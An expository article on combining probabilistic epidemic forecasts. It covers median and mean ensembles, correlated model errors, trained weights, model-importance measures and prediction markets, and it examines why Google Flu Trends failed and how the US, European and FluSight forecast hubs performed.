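Suppose five teams predict 95, 100, 105, 110 and 4,000 admissions, the last because of a software error, and hospitals report 108. The mean of the forecasts is 882 and the median is 105. The linear pool puts a fifth of its probability near 4,000, so its 50% interval stays close to the other four forecasts but its 95% interval stretches into the thousands.

On 15 February 2021, Ohio's published data contained a large spike in COVID-19 deaths, which the next week's version spread over earlier dates. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) reports that forecasts made from the unrevised data differed by orders of magnitude. It also reports that mean and median ensembles scored about equally well in most weeks, but that the mean occasionally failed badly. The US COVID-19 hub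 had already switched from the mean to the median in July 2020, taking the median of the teams' values at each quantile level. Taking the median of their probabilities would usually give the same forecast, so the choice between quantiles and probabilities matters mainly for means.

The simple average sometimes beats the median. Taylor and Taylor (2023), in *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States*, found the median very useful in the first weeks of the pandemic. But over the following 30 weeks, up to January 2021, the simple average had the better mean score, 1,274 against 1,344 (lower is better). The forecasts were of total deaths to date, and the test ended just before the Ohio episode.

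The median also discards a lone forecast that is right. If the fifth team had predicted 200 and hospitals had reported 210, the median would still have been 105, while the mean would have been 122. Screening out extreme forecasts by hand carries the same risk. Ray and colleagues note that sometimes only one or two models have captured exponential growth, and those models looked like outliers at the time.

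### How correlated errors limit the gain

Suppose N models are unbiased and equally good, so that each model's error has variance s², and any two models' errors have correlation r. The error of the average is the sum of the N errors divided by N. Its variance contains N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of rs², all divided by N²:

variance = [N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] / N² = s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

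If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the variance is s²/N. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, is then 81% smaller for an average of 28 models than for one. If r is 0.6, the variance is s²(0.6 + 0.4/28), or 0.614s², and the typical error is only about 22% smaller. At that correlation, averaging four models reduces the typical error by 16%, and the reduction cannot exceed 22.5% however many models are added.

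A correlation of 0.6 between models' errors is realistic. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) compared the errors of models that forecast COVID-19 cases for the US hub between July 2020 and December 2022, and found an average correlation of about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three clusters, the average correlation within clusters was 0.82, and with four clusters it was 0.91. They conclude that the hub's models formed a few families rather than dozens of independent views. Clustering groups similar models together, so some increase was inevitable. But when they relaxed the inclusion rule to admit 58 models and allowed 20 clusters, one cluster still held 14 models with an average correlation of 0.86. They attribute this to most teams relying on the same counts of cases, hospitalizations and deaths, and to each model being tuned for its own accuracy.

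Dudley and Eisenberg also note that the ensemble only narrowly beat the best single model in forecasting deaths. Its error was 66% of the baseline's, compared with 67% for the best model and 87% for the median one. They then imagine 28 unbiased models with independent errors, each only 5% better than the baseline, and calculate that the ensemble's error would be 0.95/28, or about 3% of the baseline's. The correct figure is 0.95/√28, or about 18%, because averaging divides the variance by N but the absolute error by √N. Their qualitative point still holds, since 18% is far below 66%. Starting from the median model's 87%, the corrected formula gives the observed 66% if r is about 0.56. That is close to 0.60, but the match may be partly luck, because the 0.60 correlation comes from forecasts of cases, and the models that forecast deaths were neither equally good nor all unbiased.

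A lead of one percentage point over the best model also understates the benefit of combining, because nobody knew beforehand which model would be best. Taylor and Taylor tested a rule that always used the forecast from the team with the best record so far. Its mean score was 1,495, which was 17% worse than the score of a simple average of all teams' forecasts.

The formula suggests that a hub needs only a few models to get most of the gain in accuracy, and experiments with archived forecasts support this. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, built ensembles of every size from US flu and COVID-19 forecasts, and every ensemble of more than three models beat the baseline. For flu admissions, going from four to seven models improved average performance by 2% (the formula gives 3% for r = 0.6). It also cut the interquartile range of scores across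 ensembles by 56.5%, so a hub with seven models depends much less on which teams join. Some of that narrowing is automatic, because larger ensembles drawn from one pool share more members. In the European hub, Becker and colleagues found that gains mostly levelled off after three or four models, and advise organizers to take the unweighted median of about four to six.

Their results give less support to the idea that hubs should recruit for diversity. Ensembles that mixed mechanistic models, which simulate how infection spreads, with statistical ones did not clearly beat ensembles of a single type. Ensembles whose members' predictions were further apart did not clearly do better either. The comparison included few single-type ensembles. The results also don't contradict the formula, because models of different types can make the same errors if they use the same data, and a model can differ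 from the rest by being worse. Still, the case for recruiting diverse models is currently based more on theory than on demonstrated gains.

### Equal or trained weights

It seems wasteful to give a poor model the same weight as a good one. Ray and colleagues tested the obvious alternative, a trained ensemble that weights models by their past scores:

wᵢ = exp(−θ · relative WISᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−θ · relative WISⱼ)

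With θ = 0, all models get the same weight, and a larger θ gives more weight to models with better (lower) scores. For three models with relative WIS of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, θ = 5 gives weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Each week the researchers chose the θ that would have worked best over the previous 12 weeks, and they kept only the ten best models.

During development, up to April 2021, the trained ensembles beat the equal-weight median for both cases and deaths. The researchers then fixed the settings and tested them on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. The trained ensembles were still better for deaths but worse for cases. A hub relying only on the development results would have chosen the worse method for cases.

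During the Delta wave in July 2021, a model called Karlen-pypm was the only one in the US hub to predict rapid growth in cases, and it had the best scores by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave began to fade, and a few weeks later its scores were the worst. A forecast can't be scored until its outcome is known, so the trained ensemble gave the model more weight just as its forecasts got worse. Much the same happened with another model during the Omicron wave in January 2022.

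Unstable rankings are a reason to weight models equally. Suppose two models make independent errors with variances of 1 and 2. Equal weights give a combined variance of 0.75. The best weights, two thirds on the better model and one third on the other, give 0.67. If the two variances then swap, those same weights give 1.0. The loss from a wrong ranking is three times the gain from a right one, so unequal weights reduce the average variance only if the ranking holds more than three quarters of the time.

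Rankings were more stable for deaths. Cases rise before deaths do, so a good model could use them to anticipate a turn in deaths, and training the ensemble identified a few models that did so consistently. The US hub adopted trained weights for deaths in November 2021. Two months later, it limited any one model's weight to 30%, after a retrospective check in which limits of 20% to 30% greatly improved case forecasts. In Europe, trained weights did worse than the equal-weight median for both cases and deaths. About half the European models covered only a few countries, so picking the ten best often left a country with very few forecasts to combine.

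Taylor and Taylor found weighting more helpful. Weights inversely proportional to past scores improved the mean score from 1,274 to 1,194, and adding a tuning parameter improved it to 1,115. But nearly all the gain came from the national series and the states with the most deaths. Elsewhere, the weighted and simple averages were almost equal. Ray and colleagues also found that weights helped with deaths.

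Longer records of each model's performance also help. The FluSight Network, a consortium of flu forecasters, weighted 21 models by past performance and tested the combined forecast on seven past seasons and one season in real time. The CDC then adopted the approach for the 2018/19 season, according to *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* (2019). Several ordinary flu seasons provide repeated evidence about each model under similar conditions, but in a new pandemic that evidence arrives one wave at a time.

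Choosing models as a group may also work better than choosing them by their individual scores. Fox and colleagues scored every possible combination of a given size on past data and kept the best one. This beat choosing the models with the best individual scores at about 90% of ensemble sizes, by 6.1% on average. A good combination contains models whose errors offset each other, which individual scores don't show.

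### What one model adds

A hub can measure a model's importance by removing it from the ensemble and seeing how much the error increases. The table shows four models whose forecasts the hub combines with a simple mean. The outcome is 100 and the mean of all four forecasts is 98.75, so the ensemble's error is 1.25.

| Model | Forecast | Its own error | Ensemble's error without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
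| A | 88 | 12 | 2.33 | 1.08 |
| B | 90 | 10 | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| C | 92 | 8 | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| D | 125 | 25 | 10.00 | 8.75 |

Model D is the least accurate but matters by far the most to the ensemble, because it is the only one that predicts too high. The ensemble does slightly better without model C, even though C is the most accurate.

*Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024) examines forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in Massachusetts for the week ending 25 December 2021. CovidAnalytics-DELPHI had the worst score of nine models, with a WIS of 123 compared with 20 for Karlen-pypm. It was also the most important to the ensemble, because the other eight had all predicted too few deaths. The paper shows algebraically that, for squared errors, a model's expected importance rises with its own accuracy, its tendency to err in the opposite direction from the others, and the similarity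 of the others' errors.

Such cases are exceptions, since more accurate models were usually more important across ten models, 50 states and 109 weeks. Even so, five of the ten made the ensemble worse when added to the other nine. Kim and colleagues also calculated importance by adding each model to every possible combination of the others and averaging the effects. This method is adapted from the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide credit among players. By this measure only two models were harmful, because it is easier to improve a small ensemble than a large one. The number of combinations doubles with each extra model, from about a thousand for ten models to 268 million for 28. The *modelimportance* software now lets hubs run both calculations on their own archives.

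Dudley and Eisenberg want hubs to publish each model's contribution and to reward it. Publishing it seems useful, but rewarding it could encourage teams to submit forecasts they don't believe, which proper scoring rules were meant to prevent. Suppose three teams submit 90 and a fourth believes the outcome will be 100. If the fourth team submits 100, the mean is 92.5, but if it submits 130, the mean is 100. A team that could guess the other forecasts would therefore maximize its expected contribution by submitting a number it doesn't believe. A high contribution one week is also weak evidence of a high contribution the next, since a model that is always too high helps only while the others are too low.

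### Adding a prediction market

Prediction markets are a natural candidate for an independent forecast to add to an ensemble. Traders bet on outcomes using any information they like, and they lose money when they are wrong. Even a market less accurate than the ensemble could improve it by adding information that the models lack.

Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, tested whether combining prediction markets with the FluSight ensemble helps. They used 16 markets on Polymarket, an online betting platform, that ran between January and May 2026. Each concerned the cumulative US rate of flu hospitalizations in a given week. The markets scored as poorly as the bottom quarter of FluSight's models, and the ensemble beat them on every score. Dudley and Magdaleno then looked for the best weighted mixture of the two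 forecasts. On the log score and the Brier score (the squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened), the best mixture gave the markets no weight. On the CRPS it gave them 18%, but this improved the score only from 1.885 to 1.873. They chose the weights on the same 16 markets that they used for scoring, which tends to make a mixture look better than it would on new data, so the lack of a clear gain is stronger evidence that the markets added little.

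For measles, there was no hub to compare with, but an ARIMA model that used only past case counts outperformed the markets. The model's log scores were about 34% better on average, and it did better than the markets in every month from January to April 2026.

Some of the markets' errors were basic. A cumulative rate can't fall, yet traders in the first flu market put 7.8% of the probability on values below the latest published figure. This share dropped to around 1% within weeks but never reached zero. An attentive trader could have profited by betting against those outcomes, but few people were trading. Weekly volume was $15,000 to $25,000, compared with about $3.7 billion for the 2024 US election.

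The study covers one platform and less than a full flu season. Dudley and Magdaleno argue that their method favored the markets, because they averaged each market's scores over the whole time it was open, including late prices set after newer data came out. But that average also includes early prices, which may have reflected older data than FluSight's forecasts did, so the direction of the bias isn't clear. The results are reasonable evidence against adding these thinly traded markets to a hub, but much weaker evidence about how well a busy market with expert traders could forecast.

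### Errors that all models share

A distribution shift can sharply raise r, the correlation between models' errors. Each model's error has a part that all the models share and a part of its own. Suppose that in calm weeks the shared part is typically 10 admissions and the individual part 20. The correlation is the shared variance divided by the total, 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2, and averaging 28 models cuts the typical error by about half. Then a new variant arrives that no model accounts for, and they all predict about 100 admissions too few. Averaging now helps very little, because it reduces only the individual part. If that part is still 20, the typical error is √(100² + 20²), or 102, for one model and √(100² + 20²/28), or just over 100, for the average of 28.

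When every model misses the same change, taking the median doesn't help because there is no outlier to discard, and better weights don't help because every model is wrong by about the same amount. The linear pool widens its intervals only when models disagree, and these models may agree closely. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that conditions are still normal. A panel of language models trained on overlapping text could have the same problem.

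Ensembles have struggled when epidemics changed quickly. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (2026) reports that the Australian ensemble performed worst during the first Omicron wave, even though all four contributing teams were submitting forecasts. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) also reports that ensembles had difficulty during rapid change. Ray and colleagues found that all their ensembles, trained or untrained, tended to overshoot when an epidemic peaked, especially when forecasting cases.

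After a shift, extra models are most useful if they draw on data that already reflect the change. Forecasters of deaths could use case counts for this. For forecasting cases, Ray and colleagues cite earlier work that looked for a similar early signal and found only modest and inconsistent improvements.

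## Why Google Flu Trends failed

People who feel ill often search the web before they see a doctor, so search data might reveal a change in an epidemic before clinics report it. Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, used searches to estimate the current share of US doctor visits due to influenza-like illness, which forecasters call a nowcast. CDC published that share with a delay of one to two weeks, while Google's estimates took about a day. Flu Trends did very well in its first tests, missed the start of the 2009 pandemic, and later overestimated flu for two years.

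### How Google chose the search terms

Google's engineers started with the 50 million most common search queries in the United States. For each one, they calculated its weekly share of all searches in nine regions and compared it with CDC's figures using a simple model:

logit(I) = α · logit(Q) + ε

Here, I is the share of doctor visits due to flu-like illness, Q is the query's share of searches, ε is the error, and logit(p) means ln(p/(1 − p)). The engineers fitted the model on some weeks, checked it on the others, and ranked the queries by how closely their estimates correlated with CDC's figures. They then added together the top-ranked queries, and the sum of the best 45 gave the closest match.

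The final model had that sum as its only input, and the engineers fitted it to 1,152 data points, covering 128 weeks in each of nine regions. The data included only four winters. The engineers left out the weeks between flu seasons, when CDC published no figures.

With 50 million candidate queries and only four winters of data, many queries could match flu by coincidence, because anything that peaks every winter will correlate with it. Searches about high school basketball ranked in the top 100, so the method could not reliably distinguish searches related to flu from searches that only peak in winter. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes the engineers as weeding out such terms, and argues that they should have taken them as a warning of overfitting, which means fitting accidents of past data that won't recur. According to the engineers, the basketball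 searches were left out because they ranked below the cutoff of 45.

Google Flu Trends' estimates initially matched CDC's figures closely, with an average correlation of 0.90 on the data used to fit the model and 0.97 on 42 later weeks that the engineers had set aside. Testing on later weeks is stricter than splitting the data at random. But the test season, 2007–08, was another ordinary winter, so the test gave little evidence of how the model would perform under distribution shift.

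### The pandemic and the rebuilt model

A new H1N1 influenza virus reached the United States in spring 2009, and CDC's figures for flu-like illness jumped in the week ending 2 May. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared those figures with the estimates Google had published at the time. Google's total for flu-like illness above the seasonal baseline during the spring wave was 3% of CDC's.

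Google and CDC staff looked for the reason in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011). They found that searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia made up 48% of the original model's search volume, and searches about flu symptoms only 8%. In earlier winters, the complication searches had risen and fallen with flu. During the pandemic, people made fewer of them than the level of flu-like illness suggested, while searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking CDC's figures. So the model had relied heavily on searches about illnesses that accompany flu in winter, and their relationship to flu changed.

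Google launched a rebuilt model in September 2009. It used about 160 queries, and 72% of them contained the word "flu", up from 14% in the original model. Its estimates for the spring wave had a correlation of 0.95 with the CDC's figures, compared with 0.29 for the original. But the engineers had fitted the new model to those same weeks, so the 0.95 is weak evidence that it would have detected the pandemic in real time.

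Google also replaced its previously published estimates with the new model's. Anyone who downloaded the series afterwards would have seen estimates that captured 94% of the spring wave's excess illness, rather than the 3% captured by the originals. Olson and colleagues could compare the two because they had the original estimates from August 2009. A hub's dated archive keeps original forecasts available for such comparisons.

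Correlation was also a poor measure of success. Olson and colleagues give an R² of 0.91 for the original model in the spring wave, while Cook and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29. The two groups counted different weeks, and Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of intense media attention. Correlation also doesn't measure whether estimates are too high or too low overall, so a model that always gives double the right answer has a correlation of 1.

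### Two years of overestimates

The rebuilt model did reasonably well in the autumn wave of 2009. InformationWeek's *How Google Flu Trends Blew It* reports that Google had planned to update the model every year but left it unchanged because it seemed to be working. Between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, it estimated that flu-like illness accounted for 10.6% of doctor visits, while the peak in CDC's data was 6.1%.

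Copeland, Romano and colleagues explain in *Google Disease Trends* (2013) that Google's engineers cared more about when a flu season started and peaked than about its size. But Olson and colleagues calculate that Flu Trends also got the timing wrong, putting the start of the 2012–13 season eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late.

Google revised the model in 2013 to reduce the effect of media coverage. The following season, its estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and its peak was about 30% above CDC's. For 2014–15, Google introduced a model that was updated with CDC's data throughout the season. In August 2015, *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* announced that Google would stop running its own site and give the search data to research institutions. Google told MobiHealthNews, in *Google Flu Trends website shuts down*, that the decision did not reflect doubts about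 accuracy.

### What caused the errors

Overfitting to winter is a good explanation for the 2009 failure. Google never published the model's 45 search terms, so *The Parable of Google Flu* inferred the overfitting from the huge number of candidate queries and from the failure itself. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) later supported this inference using Google Correlate, a public tool that found searches matching a given time series. The searches that matched CDC data up to March 2009 included "march vacation" and "basketball standings". When the data ran to May 2010, which included the pandemic, the matches were mostly about flu. Google's rebuilt model also had more flu-related terms, so overfitting to winter is a weaker explanation for the errors after 2011.

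*The Parable of Google Flu* considers changes to Google's own search product a more likely cause of those later errors. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Suppose 3% of doctor visits are for flu-like illness, and a new suggestion leads half the people who search for flu to make a second flu search. The same number of sick people now produces 1.5 times as many flu searches. A model that treats searches as roughly proportional to illness will raise its estimate to about 4.5%.

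Google supplied the search data that Flu Trends used as inputs, and its changes to the search engine altered the relation between those inputs and flu levels. Google had commercial reasons to improve its search engine whether or not the changes disrupted Flu Trends. A hospital's AI model is exposed to the same kind of shift if another company supplies the software that prepares its inputs and updates that software without notice.

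The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked Flu Trends' errors. Suggested searches and diagnoses could plausibly have increased both kinds of search. But the researchers didn't know which queries the model used, and they couldn't compare users who had seen the new features with users who hadn't. The timing also fits only partly, because estimates were already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, before Google reported the diagnosis feature, so that feature probably didn't start the problem.

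Google's engineers hypothesized that Flu Trends overestimated flu in 2012–13 because heavy news coverage led worried but healthy people to search for it. They had expected news-driven spikes in searches to last up to a week, but these lasted for months. They calculated that their revised method would have reduced the gap between Google's and the CDC's estimates that season to about one percentage point, but they had chosen the revisions after seeing the errors.

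The strongest objection in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) is that the overestimates were already proportionally large in 2011–12, before the surge in media coverage. Lazer and colleagues also point out that the 2009 model had done relatively well during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic, when coverage was intense, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Google had fitted the model to data from 2005–06 and the first pandemic wave. Some sudden change in searching did occur in 2012–13, since Yang and colleagues' separate model also missed the peak, by one week. Media coverage probably made that season's overestimates worse, but it can't explain both years.

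The researchers could test the pattern of the errors directly, and they found that one week's error helped predict the next week's and that the errors varied with the time of year. Google could therefore have corrected part of the problem without knowing its cause.

### Comparing Flu Trends with CDC's older data

*The Parable of Google Flu* compares three ways of estimating the current share of doctor visits due to flu-like illness. The errors are in percentage points.

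| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| CDC data at least two weeks old, adjusted for season | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

Flu Trends had fresher information than the second method, but its average error was 56% larger. Adding it to the CDC data still reduced the error by 25%, so the searches contained useful information. The combined method used Flu Trends' recent errors as an input. If Flu Trends had estimated 5% two weeks ago and the CDC then reported 3.5%, the method could lower this week's estimate by about 1.5 percentage points.

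A weakness of this comparison is that it used CDC's final, revised figures. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, repeated it with the figures available at the time. They corrected Flu Trends each week with a model that used the previous three weeks of data. With the 2012–13 season excluded, the correction reduced Flu Trends' mean squared error by 44%, from 0.382 to 0.215. A forecast from CDC's first-release data alone had an error of 0.301.

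Kandula and Shaman also say that the corrected nowcast was more accurate than CDC's own first report, which comes out about a week later. Their tables don't support this, since they list an error of about 0.14 for the first report. For one-week-ahead estimates in 2012–13, the correction would have removed 89% of Flu Trends' error and prevented an extreme failure, but the remaining error of 0.617 would still have been larger than the 0.431 from CDC data alone.

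ARGO, Yang and colleagues' model, goes further by reweighting individual searches. Its inputs are 100 search terms and the flu levels from each of the previous 52 weeks. Every week it refits itself to the latest two years of data, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. On average it kept 14 of the search terms. From March 2009 to July 2015, ARGO's mean absolute error was 35% lower than that of a persistence forecast, which repeats the previous week's CDC figure. *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn* (Santillana, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) presented an earlier outside revision that also refitted its search terms each week, but its error was 5% higher than that of persistence. The past flu data were probably an important part of ARGO's advantage.

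### How well the latest observation does

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) found that persistence was more accurate than Flu Trends from March 2007 to August 2015, with a mean absolute error of 0.20 percentage points compared with 0.38. With CDC's first-release figures, where available, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42, so data revisions explain only part of the gap. A forecast that repeated the value from a year earlier did much worse, with an error of 0.73.

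Persistence recovers quickly from a shift because it has no parameters fitted to older data. Suppose flu-like illness averages 2% of visits, and a fitted model predicts that each week's value will move a fifth of the way back toward 2%. If the share then settles around 4%, the model's forecasts will average 3.6% until someone refits it, while persistence forecasts will average 4%. *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* describes a mathematical analysis by Castle that reaches a similar conclusion for an undetected shift in the average.

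Persistence can't anticipate a change in direction. In 2012–13, weekly changes in Flu Trends' estimates had a correlation of 0.50 with the changes in CDC's figures, compared with 0.13 for persistence. Even in its worst season, Flu Trends could still have helped someone tell whether flu was rising.

### What routine scoring would have shown

Yang and colleagues scored each season against persistence. A relative error above 1 is worse than persistence.

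| Season | Persistence error (percentage points) | Flu Trends, relative error | ARGO, relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 0.259 | 1.26 | 0.57 |
| 2011–12 | 0.135 | 3.28 | 0.75 |
| 2012–13 | 0.325 | 5.03 | 0.65 |
| 2013–14 | 0.212 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 2014–15 | 0.295 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

An evaluator could have seen the first sign of trouble in May 2011, when Flu Trends finished the season 26% worse than persistence forecasts. This was weak evidence, because the persistence forecasts used revised data and might not have beaten Flu Trends using the figures first released. An evaluator who checked only correlation would have seen no problem, since Flu Trends scored 0.97 that season and persistence scored 0.95.

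Weekly scoring could have alerted Google to the problem around January 2012, when Flu Trends' estimates were about 65% too high. By May 2012, its error was more than three times that of a persistence forecast, a gap that would have been hard to dismiss. The overestimates didn't make headlines until February 2013. Scoring wouldn't have shown whether overfitting, the search product or the media was responsible, but Google could have started recalibrating a year earlier.

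The same scores would have shown an improvement after 2013. Flu Trends beat persistence in both of its last two seasons, though ARGO still did much better. But over 30 weeks of the 2013–14 season, Lazer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between Flu Trends, with an error of 0.211, and a model using older CDC data and the time of year, with an error of 0.233.

### How far one case can be generalized

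Flu Trends shows that a model can pass a test on later, unseen data and still fail when conditions change. It can't show how often similar systems fail, because it is famous for failing. Its record covers one pandemic and a few ordinary seasons, during which Google changed the model three times.

The Flu Trends case is weaker evidence for the broader view, defended by Katsikopoulos and colleagues, that simple rules tend to beat complex models in unstable conditions. ARGO is far more complex than persistence and beat it in every season in the table. However, Yang and colleagues designed ARGO after seeing how Flu Trends had gone wrong, and their comparison was retrospective. Kandula and Shaman report that their own search-based nowcasts had no large errors in 2017–18 and 2018–19, two seasons with unusually large outbreaks.

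While Flu Trends was still running, one team in CDC's first flu challenge also put it to a more modest use. The team used Flu Trends estimates to fill in the latest few weeks, for which CDC's figures were missing or likely to change. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* describes the method.

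## How the hubs performed in real time

Google published flu estimates for nearly seven years, and outside researchers showed that repeating CDC's latest figure would often have been more accurate. Hub organizers make that comparison themselves, using forecasts they archived before the outcomes were known. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub is especially informative because it collected forecasts of both deaths and cases, and the two performed very differently.

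### COVID-19 deaths and cases

The hub's forecasts of deaths were fairly good. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* scored forecasts up to four weeks ahead, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The hub's ensemble had a relative WIS of 0.61, so its error was 39% lower than the persistence baseline's. Of the 26 other models, 17 also beat the baseline. The ensemble's 50% intervals contained the observed deaths 53% of the time, and its 95% intervals did so 90% of the time. It was the only model for which both figures were within five percentage points of the stated coverage.

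Most of the other models were overconfident. Covid19Sim-Simulator's central predictions, for example, were on average 15% closer to the outcome than the baseline's, so it would have ranked above the baseline on those alone. But its 95% intervals contained only 34% of outcomes, and the penalties for those misses left it with a relative WIS of 1.02, slightly worse than the baseline.

The ensemble was the only model to rank in the top half for more than 75% of the outcomes it forecast, and the only one to beat the baseline in every location. Its relative WIS ranged from 0.4 in New York, New Jersey and Indiana to 0.9 in Vermont, Guam and the US Virgin Islands. But it was rarely the best forecast for a particular state and week, and it came first less often than any other model. When more than 20 teams predict the same number, one of them will usually be closer than the median, but which team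 is closest changes from one forecast to the next.

Errors grew with the horizon, but so did the models' advantage over the baseline. Only 11 models had a better average WIS than the baseline one week ahead, while 19 did four weeks ahead. The baseline's WIS nearly doubled between those horizons, from 35.8 to 70.1, because deaths had more time to move away from the last reported figure. Two teams regularly forecast deaths in all 50 states 20 weeks ahead. Their average WIS was about three to four times as high at 20 weeks as at one week, and the largest part of the increase came from predicting too few deaths.

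Case forecasts performed much worse than death forecasts. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts from late July 2020 to December 2021. At the level of states and territories, 7 of 22 models beat the baseline, compared with 18 of 27 for deaths (both counts include the hub's ensemble). At the national level, 11 models beat the baseline for cases. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic scale.

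Coverage was worst when people most needed a warning. As cases climbed in the winter of 2020, and again in the Delta and Omicron waves, 95% intervals contained less than half of the outcomes. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts for states had coverage this low. The CDC was checking coverage during the pandemic, and after these repeated failures it stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. The last set it posted had the highest WIS of the whole period, and in most places reported cases fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

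### Why deaths were easier to forecast

Most people who die of COVID-19 are first reported as cases. Suppose 1% of reported cases die, typically three weeks after the report. If weekly cases rise from 10,000 to 20,000, a forecaster can expect weekly deaths to rise from about 100 to about 200 three weeks later, without predicting how the virus will spread in the meantime. Forecasting cases the same way would require a reliable count of something that happens before a positive test. Lopez and colleagues point out that routine surveillance provides no such clear signal. Web searches, medical claims and online surveys had improved case forecasts only modestly, and wastewater studies had given mixed results.

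Nearly all the teams forecasting deaths used case counts as an early signal. Of the 28 models evaluated, 24 took case counts as an input, and the four exceptions included the baseline and the ensemble. Forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalizations in France also did well, and those models generally used local case counts too.

This explanation is plausible, but the US comparison can't establish it. The two evaluations cover different sets of models, and the one for deaths ends before Omicron. Cases were also harder to measure consistently, because states defined them differently and home testing changed which infections got reported. Lopez and colleagues reached essentially the same results after leaving out weeks with revised or outlying counts. That check would detect a sudden reporting error but not a gradual change in who gets tested.

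Europe's COVID-19 hub offers a fairer comparison, since it collected forecasts of deaths and cases over the same 52 weeks, from March 2021 to March 2022, including the first Omicron wave. In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues found that the ensemble's performance on deaths stayed stable from one to four weeks ahead, while its performance on cases declined as the horizon lengthened. One would expect this if forecasters could use case counts to anticipate deaths several weeks ahead. The ensemble scored better than 91% of the individual models' forecasts for deaths and 83% for cases. Sherratt and colleagues advise users to put more weight on death forecasts than on case forecasts beyond two weeks.

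The European scores probably make the forecasts look somewhat better than they did to people using them at the time. The researchers removed forecasts from around any data point that a later release changed by more than 5%, and nobody could have known in advance which points would change that much.

An early signal also has to keep the same relationship to the outcome it predicts. If vaccination halves the share of cases who die, the forecaster in the example will predict 200 deaths and see about 100, until someone updates the ratio. Deaths are predictable partly because they come weeks after the infections that cause them, so a hospital or health department that wants to act early would rather have a good forecast of cases.

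### Flu after the target changed

The pandemic disrupted flu forecasting too. People's habits of seeing a doctor changed, and COVID-19 patients added to the count of flu-like illness, so in 2021–22 FluSight switched its target to hospital admissions with confirmed flu. Teams had little past data to learn from, because hospitals had begun reporting these admissions nationally only during the pandemic and weren't required to until February 2022.

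According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. The totals include the baseline itself, and the ensemble beat it in both seasons. The ensemble's rank fell from second to fifth, but its relative WIS improved from 0.82 to 0.77. Its coverage got worse, with the share of outcomes inside its 95% intervals falling from 89% to 86% one week ahead and from 83% to 78% four weeks ahead.

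The timing and intensity of the 2023–24 season were within the pre-pandemic range. CDC found that the ensemble beat 27 of 28 models and that the baseline beat only nine. The one model ahead of the ensemble was Flusion, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the software firm JMP. Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Flusion* that the admissions data contained only one season with a typical flu pattern when they built the model, so they also trained it on two older series, one from doctor visits and laboratory tests and one from a selected group of hospitals. Their later experiments suggest that it did well mainly because it learned from several series and many locations at once. They left the 2009 pandemic and the two seasons of very low flu activity out of the training data. That choice suited an ordinary season, but the 2023–24 results can't show how the model would do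 in another pandemic.

*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) scored forecasts from three flu seasons by the same method. The table shows the results for the FluSight ensemble and the baseline, averaged over states and territories.

| Season | Ensemble WIS | Baseline WIS | Ratio | Ensemble, 95% coverage | Baseline, 95% coverage |
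|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 62 | 85 | 0.73 | 81% | 68% |
| 2023–24 | 43 | 57 | 0.74 | 92% | 86% |
| 2024–25 | 75 | 125 | 0.60 | 91% | 78% |

The ensemble's WIS was 74% higher in 2024–25 than the year before, yet its lead over the baseline grew. That season had several peaks and rapid changes, which make forecasting harder, especially for a baseline that always predicts no change. So neither the higher WIS nor the lower ratio shows that the forecasters' skill changed. The figures for 2022–23 probably make both forecasts look better than they were, because the researchers needed six weeks of submissions before they could start scoring, and most of that autumn's steep rise happened in those weeks.

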